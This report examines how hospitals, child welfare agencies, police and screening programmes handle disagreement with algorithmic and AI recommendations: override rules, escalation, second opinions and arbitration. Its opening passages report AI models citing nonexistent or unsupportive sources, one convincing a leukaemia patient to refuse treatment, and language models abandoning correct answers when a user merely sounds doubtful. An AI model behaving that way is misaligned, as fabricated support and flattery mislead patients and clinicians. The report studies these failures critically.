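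**Asking for sources.** A physician can ask the model which guideline or study supports its answer, rather than whether it is sure, then open the document and find the passage. She needs to open it because the model may cite a source that doesn't exist. Critics alleged that an Accenture paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

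An AI may cite a real source that does not support its claim. Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia whose AI convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. His son obtained opinions from two doctors who had written a study the AI cited, and they contradicted the AI. Riley still refused treatment, and by the time he relented it was too late to save him.

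The physician can also enter the same facts in a new session and ask an open question, without mentioning the first answer or her own view. Neither the earlier answer nor her objection can then influence the response. Telling the model to ignore her opinion is not an adequate substitute, because in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI often reproduced the physicians' diagnoses despite an instruction to disregard them. The neutral question in Manoranjan and colleagues' experiment lends this approach some support, although it was asked in the same conversation as the first answer.

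If the two sessions disagree, the answer is unstable and the physician should look further. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the same model can make the same mistake twice, so she may want to consult a different model or a colleague. She should also use the same wording in both sessions. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 aneurysm cases, each written in four versions that differed in narrative perspective and emotional tone. The wording affected each model differently, and no version consistently brought the advice closer to the specialists' consensus.

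When someone challenges a model's recommendation, the institution should log the first answer, the exact words of the challenge, the reply and the decision that followed. Without this record, a successful challenge can hide the model's error from other staff. If a physician gets the model to correct a wrong dose and copies only the corrected dose into the patient's notes, the pharmacist won't know about the error, and the next physician to ask may get the wrong dose again. The log also lets a colleague see whether the model changed its answer because the physician supplied a missing test result or only because she sounded doubtful.

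Once the hospital knows how the cases turned out, it can also use the log to estimate how often objections from its own staff lead the model to change right answers, and how often they lead it to change wrong ones. The hospital could use those rates to decide whether to encourage staff to argue with the model.

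## Overriding the recommendation: who may do it and what it costs them

Most risk scores don't change when a caseworker objects to them, so if she thinks a score is wrong, she has to override it. Her institution decides whether she may do that alone, must explain her decision, needs a superior's agreement, or may not do it at all. These rules also determine how much more work it takes to override a recommendation than to follow it.

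| Rule | Who does the extra work | Default outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | Nobody, since staff have to decide every case anyway | None | Child welfare screening in Douglas County, Colorado |
| Written reason | The member of staff who disagrees | The recommendation | A proposal for child welfare screening |
| Supervisor's approval | The member of staff who disagrees, and the supervisor | The recommendation, unless the supervisor agrees | The highest-risk calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
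| One direction only | Staff who want the permitted change; those who want the opposite change have no route | The recommendation | Spanish police assessments of gender violence |
| No override | Anyone who disagrees has to find another route, such as escalation or an appeal | The recommendation | The lender's rule on credit scores of 580 or below |

If staff must explain in writing why they overrode a recommendation, disagreeing may take a paragraph when agreeing takes one click, so a busy caseworker with a mild doubt will probably agree. Written reasons are still useful, because a supervisor can check them and the institution can search a year's worth for repeated faults. But this rule makes only the staff who disagree answerable for their judgement, and research on flight crews suggests that being answerable reduces automation bias. A unit that overrides 50 recommendations in 1,000 could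 also ask for reasons in a random 50 of the 950 cases where staff agreed. That would double the writing and give staff some incentive to think before agreeing.

Forbidding all overrides prevents mistaken ones, but it can make staff less willing to use the system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

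### A supervisor's approval in Allegheny County

Call workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, or "screen in." In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20. One model estimates the risk that each child will end up living outside the home, and another estimates the risk of a further report. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report.

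If any child scores 18 or more for placement outside the home, the tool flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in". The worker may still screen it out, but only with a supervisor's approval. On other reports, workers can depart from the score without approval.

The county later discovered that the tool had shown some wrong scores because its database queries sometimes returned zero when a family did have a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault to test whether workers follow a score when it is wrong (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). They published a fuller analysis in 2022 (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). It covers 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced and 10,946 from afterwards, excluding those over which workers had no discretion. The researchers recalculated the scores to find which reports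 should have been flagged.

| Share of reports screened in | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that should carry a flag | 65% | 77% |
| Other reports | 61% | 49% |
| All reports | 63% | 57% |

The new pattern of investigations seems to have been at least as well targeted as the old one. The share of investigated reports that led to services for the family rose from 14% to 17%, and the share that reopened a closed case rose from 11% to 16%.

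The rise from 65% to 77% can't simply be credited to the supervisor rule, because the flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had one. Workers could have screened out those unflagged reports on their own, but they screened them in about as often as the flagged ones. Most of the unflagged reports still had fairly high scores, which may have been enough to get the workers' attention.

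The displayed score matched the recalculated one in only 22% of reports. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, though usually not by much. Workers evidently relied on more than the displayed score. When it was too low, they screened in more reports than when the same recalculated score was displayed correctly, and those investigations were more likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The same was true of the reports with missing flags.

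After adjustment for other differences, the odds that a worker would screen in a report were about 2.4 times as high when a flag was wrongly shown as when there was no flag. The resulting investigations were also less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. There were only 41 reports with wrongly shown flags, so neither difference met the study's standard of statistical significance. But the pattern is consistent with the approval rule. A worker can screen in a flagged report without permission but must persuade a supervisor before screening it out. If the worker doesn't think that is worth the trouble, the family goes through a needless investigation.

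The study's main weakness is that the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero can lower a count only if the family has a record, so the fault probably affected families with longer histories more. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from other information about the case. Workers may therefore have screened in the underscored reports because those children were in more danger, rather than because they had detected the fault. This would still be a good use of their discretion.

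The workers were well placed to use that discretion. They could hear what the caller said and look up the family's correct records, and many had done the job before the tool existed. Workers who have always had a score may be less practised at reading the records for themselves. The tool also did not display the data behind its scores. A zero beside a family with a long history might have alerted someone to the fault, though Fogliato and colleagues warn that displaying the data could also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

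### Raising a risk level in Spain

Spain's police use VioGén, an interior ministry system introduced in 2007, to assess the risk that a woman who has suffered gender violence will be attacked again. An officer fills in a form about the woman, the aggressor and the violence, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much police protection she receives. The software uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the same questions about overrides apply to both.

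Officers using Spain's domestic violence system could raise a woman's risk level if they thought it was too low, but they accepted about 95% of the system's scores, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Some women whom the system had rated at no risk or low risk were abused again, and dozens of them were murdered.

These deaths show that the system and the police missed some women in grave danger, but the 95% figure alone does not establish automation bias. If the software were right 95% of the time, officers who overrode every error and nothing else would also accept 95% of its recommendations. Under a rule that only lets officers raise the level, the accepted cases also include every one in which an officer thought the level was too high.

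The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) set the rules for the overhauled system, VioGén-2, from 30 June 2025. It describes the officer as making the final decision, whether or not she agrees with the system, but its provisions on changing the risk level only let officers raise it. They may do so after the first assessment and each later one if they consider it necessary for the woman's protection, based on signs that the form does not capture. At later assessments, they also consider information from other institutions.

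Neither provision mentions needing a supervisor's approval or a written reason to raise the level, but a higher level creates more work for the police. They have to reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days, a high-risk case within seven days, and an extreme-risk case within 72 hours. Each level also carries compulsory protection measures. If the officer cannot arrange all of them, she has to tell whoever controls the staff and equipment, and record the problem in the system. An officer in an overstretched unit may therefore hesitate to raise the level.

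An officer who thinks the level is too high has fewer options. She can wait for the next assessment, or she can correct a mistaken answer and complete the form again within 72 hours, before the file goes to court. Repeating the form is meant to improve the information in it, but it could also let an officer change a doubtful answer to get a different level, and the records would not show an override.

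The overhaul also removed the "no risk" level, so the lowest result a woman can now receive from VioGén-2 is low risk. Unlike the power to override, this change helps her even if the officer accepts every result without thinking. But Europa Press' *Interior sitúa en 106.992 los casos activos por violencia de género* (2026) reports only 1,046 cases at high or extreme risk, about 1% of the total, so an officer who sees a danger the form misses will usually be looking at a low or medium result.

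*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the ministry is preparing another protocol with new risk factors, after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders. The next government will have to introduce it. Once the form includes a danger sign, protection no longer depends on an officer noticing the sign and deciding to override the recommendation.

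### Why allow overrides in only one direction?

A one-way rule makes sense if one kind of error is much worse than the other. An override is worthwhile on average when

**share of overrides that correct an error > cost of a mistaken override / (cost of a mistaken override + cost of an uncorrected error)**

Suppose leaving a woman in danger unprotected is nine times as bad as protecting a woman who doesn't need it. Raising the recommended level is then worthwhile if it was too low in more than one in ten of the raised cases. Lowering it is worthwhile only if it was too high in more than nine in ten of the lowered cases, and few officers could be that reliable.

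The approval rule in Allegheny County also favours intervention. However, a child welfare investigation can harm a family, so it is harder than in the Spanish case to weigh the harm of an unnecessary intervention against the harm of a missed one. In Spain, protection also takes staff time, and if officers raise the risk level too freely, patrols may have less time for the women in most danger.

### Free overrides in child welfare

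Caseworkers in Douglas County may depart from a risk score without asking anyone. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county gave randomly chosen teams access to a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams were supposed to discuss the report and reach an initial view before opening the score, then consider it in their final decision.

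The score rarely changed anyone's mind. If it matched the team's view, the caseworkers noted this with satisfaction and went on to the next report. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score conflicted with their view, they usually explained it away by saying that the model put too much weight on old records or on a single factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked information about the family's circumstances. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, and in both the team had meant to screen out the report but reversed its decision after seeing a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other).

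The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its own view. If a team and the model had made the same error, it would have gone unexamined, even though the teams had formed their views first. Some objections were mistaken because caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the model did not use them. A supervisor could have caught that mistake by comparing a written reason for the objection with a list of the model's inputs.

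Letting staff override freely at least avoids the problem seen in Allegheny, where staff investigated to avoid an argument. But it did not remove all pressure. One team that decided to screen out a report worried that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score". The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. Eiermann and colleagues did not compare the decisions with what later happened to the children, so we cannot tell from their study whether the caseworkers were right to ignore the scores.

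In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared staff decisions with a policy based on a similar score. They studied about 130,000 records from a large county in the western United States, where screening teams used the score but were free to depart from it. The policy would have predicted removals from home over the next two years better than the teams' actual decisions, which did not predict them.

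This comparison partly favours the model, because its developers built it to predict removal, while screening teams have to apply a legal test of whether a child is at imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect. Much of the evidence for that test is in the current report, which the model does not use. Vaithianathan also belongs to the university centre that helped Douglas County develop its tool. Still, the teams had only about 15 minutes per report, and a model may well be better at weighing a long family history in that time.

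The study's evidence on how the score affected decisions is weaker. The county could display the score only in morning meetings, so afternoon meetings offered a natural comparison. Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and that the effect faded. The abstract describes a before-and-after comparison of the two sessions, but according to the limitations section, unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. The raw figures show a higher, not lower, investigation rate for teams that used the score (46% of reports) than for teams that did not (39%).

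Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every report scored as high or very high risk unless the screening team overrides this default and gives its reasons. They did not test this rule. It would probably make staff follow the score more often, but this helps only if the rule deters more mistaken overrides than sound ones. It might, because a caseworker with a good reason may find an override easier to justify in writing than one with a vague feeling. But she may also be more worried about having her name on the file if the child later comes to harm.

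### Evidence that overrides reduce accuracy

The strongest evidence against letting people override recommendations freely comes from the courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events.

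In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) found that US federal probation officers did not improve prediction when they replaced a risk tool's classification with their own. Fogliato and colleagues review studies of business decisions, which found that overriding automated pricing and stock-ordering systems can reduce performance. Store managers did better, however, when they considered something the ordering system left out, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop.

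Overrides can also be unfair. In research on bail in Kentucky that the same review describes, judges overrode low- and moderate-risk predictions more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But in Allegheny County, human discretion narrowed the racial gap. Workers using the tool screened in 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of the others. If the tool had decided alone and screened in the same total number of reports, the rates would have been 66% and 51%.

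The Allegheny results are compatible with the findings on judges, because staff can be good at ignoring miscalculated scores and still make decisions worse by overriding correctly calculated ones. The Allegheny study examined what workers did when the displayed score was miscalculated. Angelova and colleagues examined whether judges' overrides were better than the recommendations they replaced, including correctly calculated ones.

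A Maryland study closer to the Allegheny test examined judges who sometimes received sentencing recommendations containing human calculation errors. Fogliato and colleagues report that the judges became more lenient when the recommended sentence for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. Professionals may therefore resist errors in one direction and follow them in the other, which an overall override rate would not show.

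### When staff know something the model does not

An override is most likely to help when it rests on a fact the model did not have. In Douglas County, the model had no access to the current report, so it could not take into account that a child had just been injured or that a parent had recently stopped taking medication. Caseworkers also knew which families already had a social worker, and could judge whether the person making the allegation was involved in a bitter divorce.

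Staff may also know that one of the model's inputs is wrong or refers to the wrong person. The Allegheny tool sometimes counted no previous contacts for a family whose records the worker could see on another screen. In Douglas County, caseworkers thought one score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was now staying with a step-parent.

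Staff have a weaker case for overriding when they only want to give a different weight to something the model has already counted. A caseworker who screens out a report because the family's many earlier contacts are "from the past" may be right, but the model's weight for such contacts is based on a very large number of other families. Decades of research have found that statistical models often outperform experts at combining the same information. New information isn't always useful either, and it seems not to have helped the judges who overreacted to striking events.

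Spain's rule comes close to making this distinction, because officers are supposed to base an increase on signs that the form does not capture. Other institutions could ask anyone who overrides a recommendation to state what she knows that is not among the system's inputs, and show her a list of those inputs while she answers. Without the list, staff may guess. Some Douglas County caseworkers admitted that they had not read the training materials and did not know which records were used to calculate the score.

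An institution might also want to give more freedom to staff whose overrides usually turn out well, as those of the best judges did. But it would need about 100 overrides with known outcomes to estimate one person's success rate to within ten percentage points, and many caseworkers won't make that many in several years. It could learn sooner which kinds of override turn out well by grouping all staff's overrides by the reason given. If overrides based on a recent injury usually prove right and those that discount old records usually prove wrong, it could let staff make the first kind alone and require a supervisor's approval for the second.

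## Second opinions and escalation to a senior colleague

When a caseworker needs approval for an override, her supervisor judges her objection, but a colleague who gives a second opinion judges the case itself and may find an error that nobody had objected to.

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, sort clinical second opinions by who or what sets them off:

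| What prompts it | Typical occasion | Who decides if the opinions differ |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | She doubts a diagnosis, or wonders whether a treatment is necessary | The patient, who chooses which doctor to follow |
| The physician | She is unsure, or a colleague knows more about the condition | The physician in charge |
| The type of case | German breast screening, where a second expert automatically checks the first reading | Depends on the local procedure |

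Kempt and Nagel think a physician who asks for a second opinion should hand over all her evidence, and that the colleague should take as much care as with a first diagnosis. Many consultations are more casual. A colleague who hears "Does this look like sepsis to you?" in a corridor gets only the facts the first physician thought worth mentioning, along with a strong hint of the answer. In a blinded review, the colleague sees the patient's scans, slides or records but not the first diagnosis. An informed review includes the first diagnosis as well.

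### How often a second look changes the diagnosis

The best-known evidence on independent readings comes from breast pathology. In a study that Elmore and colleagues published in 2015, 115 US pathologists each read 60 biopsy slides without seeing anyone else's diagnosis, and about 75% of their readings matched an expert panel's consensus. The researchers later used these readings to simulate second opinions. When every case received one, the error rate fell from 24.7% to 18.1%, a reduction of only about a quarter. Errors should be rarer in ordinary work, because the slides included an unusually large number of borderline abnormalities.

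Studies of routine review differ widely on how often it changes a diagnosis. Kronz, Westra and Epstein examined 6,171 cases in which pathologists at Johns Hopkins Hospital had reviewed another institution's diagnosis. The review changed the diagnosis enough to affect treatment or prognosis in 1.4% of cases. At the Mayo Clinic, Van Such and colleagues compared the referral diagnoses of 286 patients from primary care with the clinic's final diagnoses. The two matched for 12% of patients and clearly differed for 21%. For the other 66%, the clinic had refined the original diagnosis.

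Differences between the patients probably explain more of the gap between 1.4% and 21% than differences between the reviewers. Primary care doctors tend to refer the patients who puzzle them, whereas Johns Hopkins reviewed slides for everyone sent there for treatment. The Mayo study also counted any clear difference in diagnosis, even if it didn't affect treatment. A changed diagnosis isn't necessarily more accurate than the original.

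None of these studies compared blinded with informed review of the same cases, so they don't show how much seeing the first opinion harms a reviewer's judgment. The experiments in which people saw an AI's answer before or after giving their own are better evidence. They give some reason to expect that an informed reviewer will miss more of the first reader's errors, though she will also finish sooner and can concentrate on the doubtful point.

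### The chain of command and the two-challenge rule

Escalation differs from a second opinion because the senior colleague can change the decision. Most hospitals have a chain of command for this. A nurse who disagrees with an order goes to the charge nurse, then to a nursing supervisor or the physician in charge, and then to a more senior physician.

Scripts help staff begin a challenge. Under the two-challenge rule, which medicine borrowed from aviation, staff state a concern at least twice if the first attempt gets no proper answer. If the second also fails, they take stronger action or go to someone more senior. TeamSTEPPS, a US training programme for clinical teams, teaches the rule alongside three phrases of increasing force: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". Following this rule, Adam Hart would have told the charge nurse twice that fluids could harm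 a dialysis patient, then called a physician himself instead of relying on one overhearing.

A script makes staff more likely to raise an error they have noticed, but it doesn't help them notice one. It also can't make the senior colleague look at the case afresh. The first person in Hart's chain of command was the charge nurse who had told him to follow the protocol. If everyone above her had also relied on the alert, he could have taken his concern to the most senior person without anyone examining the patient.

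### Martha's Rule

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a way to take concerns outside the treating team, called Martha's Rule. Martha Mills died in 2021, aged 13, after developing sepsis in hospital, where doctors were treating her for a pancreatic injury from a bicycle fall. Her family had warned that she was getting worse. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026), a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier.

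Under Martha's Rule, staff who think that a patient is deteriorating and that nobody is responding can ask a different team for an urgent review at any time. Patients and families can do the same, and staff must ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. Callers made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). The most detailed breakdown, in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), covers the first 13,481:

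| Caller | Calls | Share that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 13% led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 45% to another change in treatment. The remaining 42% ended in documented advice. Many of the other 9,145 calls were about other problems, such as delayed tests, medication or poor communication.

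Callers also often raised concerns about patients whose scores had not triggered escalation. Hospitals give patients an early warning score based on measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and a high score tells staff to escalate. If the score is low, by default nobody escalates. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these (81%), the score was too low to trigger escalation, yet 69% of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

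This is good evidence that people can catch errors of omission if they have someone to call. The figures leave out every patient for whom nobody called, so they don't measure how often the scores are wrong. "Another change" can mean only a scan or a blood test. NHS England warns against using the data to compare escalation tools, and a three-year national evaluation began only in July 2026.

Another 439 calls were made even though the score was high enough to trigger escalation. Of these, 82% led to a transfer or another change. The data don't show whether staff had ignored the score or had responded in a way the caller thought inadequate.

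The review seems cheap to provide. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven NHS trusts received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff. The government plans to extend the rule to all emergency departments by March 2028. Coverage of ordinary wards is still uneven, and NHS England's *Martha's Rule* page says that in some hospitals the rule may operate only in certain wards.

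A hospital could use the same design for disputes over AI recommendations. The caller only has to be worried about the patient and doesn't have to show that the score is wrong. The reviewers also have not committed to a plan. But the rule is for patients who are getting worse without an adequate response. It would not fit Hart's case well, because the team was responding and he thought the response was dangerous.

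### Calling another physician when the AI disagrees

Martha's Rule depends on somebody being worried. Kempt and Nagel propose a procedure that starts automatically whenever a physician and a diagnostic AI reach different conclusions.

Kempt and Nagel begin with two physicians who disagree. If they are equally competent and have the same evidence, each has reason to become less confident. They can settle the disagreement by giving their reasons, which may persuade one of them or show both that they need more tests. Kempt and Nagel argue that a diagnostic AI cannot take part in this exchange, however accurate it is, because it neither gives reasons of the relevant kind nor responds to the physician's. The physician can accept a diagnosis she cannot check or reject it without being able to explain what the AI got wrong, and she alone is responsible for the result in both cases.

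In their view, explanation software doesn't solve this problem. It can estimate which features of a case most influenced the output, but the physician has to interpret those results, and she brings her own assumptions to them.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician makes a diagnosis and the AI assesses the same case. She proceeds if the two assessments agree, but another physician must give an opinion if they conflict. Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a trusted colleague who disagrees with a diagnosis and dies before explaining why. The first physician should not simply adopt the dead colleague's view, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

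This argument is partly out of date, because language models now give reasons and answer objections. But they so often reverse their answers when a user merely expresses doubt that a reversal is poor evidence that the model took the physician's reasons into account. Calling a person still makes sense, and the physician can now tell that person how the AI justified its recommendation.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to seeking a second opinion only when a physician and an AI disagree. The two may give the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, so the physician also needs to justify relying on their agreement. If disagreement calls for another physician, they argue, then so does agreement, and the AI would make diagnosis slower. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, call the danger of relying on such agreement "false confirmation".

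Suppose a physician and an AI each answer the same yes-or-no question in 1,000 cases. Each is wrong in 100 cases, and both are wrong in 40 of them.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 840 | 60 |
| Physician wrong | 60 | 40 |

The rule sends 120 cases to a second physician. If her opinion prevails and she is right in 80% of them, she corrects 48 of the first physician's errors and overturns 12 correct diagnoses. The number of wrong diagnoses falls from 100 to 64. If she were right only half the time, she would introduce as many errors as she corrected. She may well do worse on these cases than on ordinary ones, since two competent assessors have already disagreed about them.

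Jongsma and Sand are right that most of the remaining errors (40 of 64) are in cases where the physician and the AI agreed. But finding those 40 would take another 880 reviews, or 22 for each error. Few hospitals could do that many, and missing these errors seems a weak reason to give up the rule, which corrects 36 errors with 120 reviews. A hospital could instead review a random sample of agreements, and extend the reviews to any type of case in which the sample showed many shared errors.

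The rule leaves unclear who decides when the second physician sides with the AI against the physician in charge. Kempt and Nagel write that the physician in charge settles the final diagnosis, but in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), their own summary of the paper, they write that the human opinion breaks the tie. The physician in charge would then either overrule both or carry responsibility for a diagnosis she had rejected. A hospital that adopts the rule needs to choose between these, because if the physician in charge can ignore the second physician, some of the 48 corrections won't happen.

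### What to show the further clinician

Most hospitals would probably show the second physician both the AI's recommendation and the first physician's opinion, since that is quickest. But she may then just choose between the two and not look for a third answer. She may also favour her colleague over the AI, or the reverse, regardless of the patient's condition. In Sossavi and colleagues' mammogram experiment, for instance, the second readers were more willing to correct the AI than to correct a radiologist.

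If the second physician assesses the case without seeing either opinion, her agreement with one of them is additional evidence for it. If she reaches a third diagnosis, the case is harder than anyone realised and probably needs more tests. However, blinding can also withhold useful information. A colleague who didn't know about Hart's objection, for example, could have overlooked the patient's dialysis catheter.

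The hospital can get both benefits by reviewing in two steps. The second physician first records her own view from the original evidence. She then reads the two opinions and the reasons for them, talks to her colleague and gives a final view. This also preserves the exchange of reasons that Kempt and Nagel value. A two-step review takes longer, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse.

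Kempt and Nagel recognise that if the AI gives its diagnosis first, the first physician could work backwards to match it, and the rule would never lead to a second opinion. They suggest a system that responds only after she has made her diagnosis.

### Can a second AI model give the second opinion?

Asking a second model is quick and costs almost nothing, but it may repeat the first one's mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random will pick the same one a third of the time. In one collection of tests, two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. For a model from Google and one from Writer, the figure was 99.9%, although the researchers knew of no direct connection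 between them.

More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. Replacing both models with more accurate ones should reduce the number of errors, but a larger proportion of the remaining errors may be ones that both make.

Asking more models for a second opinion doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models, and those that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

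At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, however, so on about 14% of them the vote went against a correct answer. An institution might therefore do better to call a person whenever the models disagree than to let them vote, which discards the minority view. This could catch many of those errors, but the benchmark doesn't show how many false alarms it would cause, and with 15 models there could be a great many.

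A second model is least suitable as a tie-breaker between a physician and an AI. If the physician is right and both models have made the same mistake, she is worse off than with one model, because she now faces what look like two independent opinions against her own.

Lu, Wang and Yin tested how second opinions affect people who already have AI advice, in three randomised experiments published in 2024. When participants always saw a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, they followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from another person or another model. When participants could choose whether to ask for a peer's opinion, those who asked sometimes relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. This gives some support for letting staff request a second opinion when they have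 doubts, but those who share the AI's error without doubting it won't ask.

### What happens to the patient in the meantime

A second opinion takes time, and the hospital has to treat the patient while she waits. If Hart's hospital had started the fluids and reviewed them half an hour later, they might already have harmed the patient. If it had withheld all treatment, a patient who had sepsis would have lost time she needed. The physician avoided both problems, at least for a while, by choosing dopamine.

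The hospital should decide before any dispute starts what will happen while a disputed recommendation awaits review, because otherwise the recommendation usually stands. This interim outcome should limit irreversible harm before the reviewer arrives, though it may not be what either side wanted. Even Martha's Rule gives callers a right to a rapid review but no right to pause treatment while they wait for it.

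Sometimes there is no time to consult anyone. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on a collision course near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

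International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports an instruction from the system, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

The crash happened because the two crews followed different authorities. If both had ignored their systems, the Boeing would probably have stayed level while the Tupolev descended beneath it, so the crash does not simply show that the machine was right and the human wrong. A rule fixed in advance lets each crew predict what the other will do, whichever authority the rule favours.

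There were good reasons to favour the machine over the controller. The two systems exchange signals directly and choose opposite manoeuvres within seconds. The controller was working alone across two workstations, with some of his equipment down for maintenance, and he didn't know what instructions the crews had received from the systems.

Few of these reasons apply to a sepsis alert. A nurse usually has minutes, nobody else's safety depends on her doing the opposite of what another nurse does, and she can see things that the alert doesn't take into account. A hospital could therefore adopt a rule that briefly favours the objector. For a patient on dialysis, for example, staff could withhold the disputed fluids for ten minutes while a named physician comes to the bedside. The rule would also have to state what the nurse should do if the physician doesn't come.

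## Arbitration when a human reader and an AI reader disagree

On a hospital ward, a doubtful recommendation usually gets a second look only if somebody asks for one and somebody else is free to come. Breast screening programmes in many countries instead have two people read every mammogram and automatically send disagreements to arbitration. Researchers have now tested AI as one of the two readers, so breast screening offers the best evidence on how people settle disagreements between a human and an AI.

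### How double reading works

The NHS Breast Screening Programme requires double reading of every mammogram in England. A case goes through up to four steps:

1. The first reader examines the images, along with any from earlier screening rounds, and decides whether the woman can go back to routine screening or needs a recall, which means further tests at an assessment clinic.
2. The second reader does the same. Some services hide the first reader's decision at this point.
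3. The service applies its own rule to determine whether the case needs arbitration.
4. If it does, a third reader or a small panel looks at the images and the readers' notes and makes the final decision.

The two main rules differ only when both readers want to recall the woman:

| First reader | Second reader | Rule 1: arbitrate disagreements only | Rule 2: arbitrate every proposed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
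| Normal | Normal | Routine screening | Routine screening |
| Recall | Normal | Arbitration | Arbitration |
| Normal | Recall | Arbitration | Arbitration |
| Recall | Recall | Assessment clinic | Arbitration |

The second rule suits services that recall too many healthy women, because the panel can also correct false alarms that both readers raised. Under either rule, a cancer that both readers miss never reaches the panel, unless the service also arbitrates cases in which the woman has reported a symptom. The programme's guidance therefore warns that an arbitrator cannot increase sensitivity (the share of cancers that lead to a recall), only specificity (the share of healthy women who are not recalled). But an arbitrator can reduce sensitivity by dismissing a cancer that one reader found.

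### Replacing the second reader with AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used past mammograms from 50,000 women, half from each of two London centres. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the AI system, made by Google, was not designed to read, such as those with implants, and 44 with inadequate records. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which appear after a normal result but before the next screening, and 235 were found at the next round three years later. If the AI could detect some of the 371 later cancers at the original screening, women might get treatment years sooner.

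The researchers paired the first reader's original decision with the second reader's in one arm of the study and with the AI's in the other. They then applied each centre's own arbitration rule. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every proposed recall. This produced 8,732 arbitrations across the two arms. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, made new decisions on all of them, without affecting any patient's care.

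| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women not recalled (specificity) | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

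The figures before arbitration count a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her. The 100% figure is true almost by definition, because the original screening could find a cancer only if one of its readers had flagged it.

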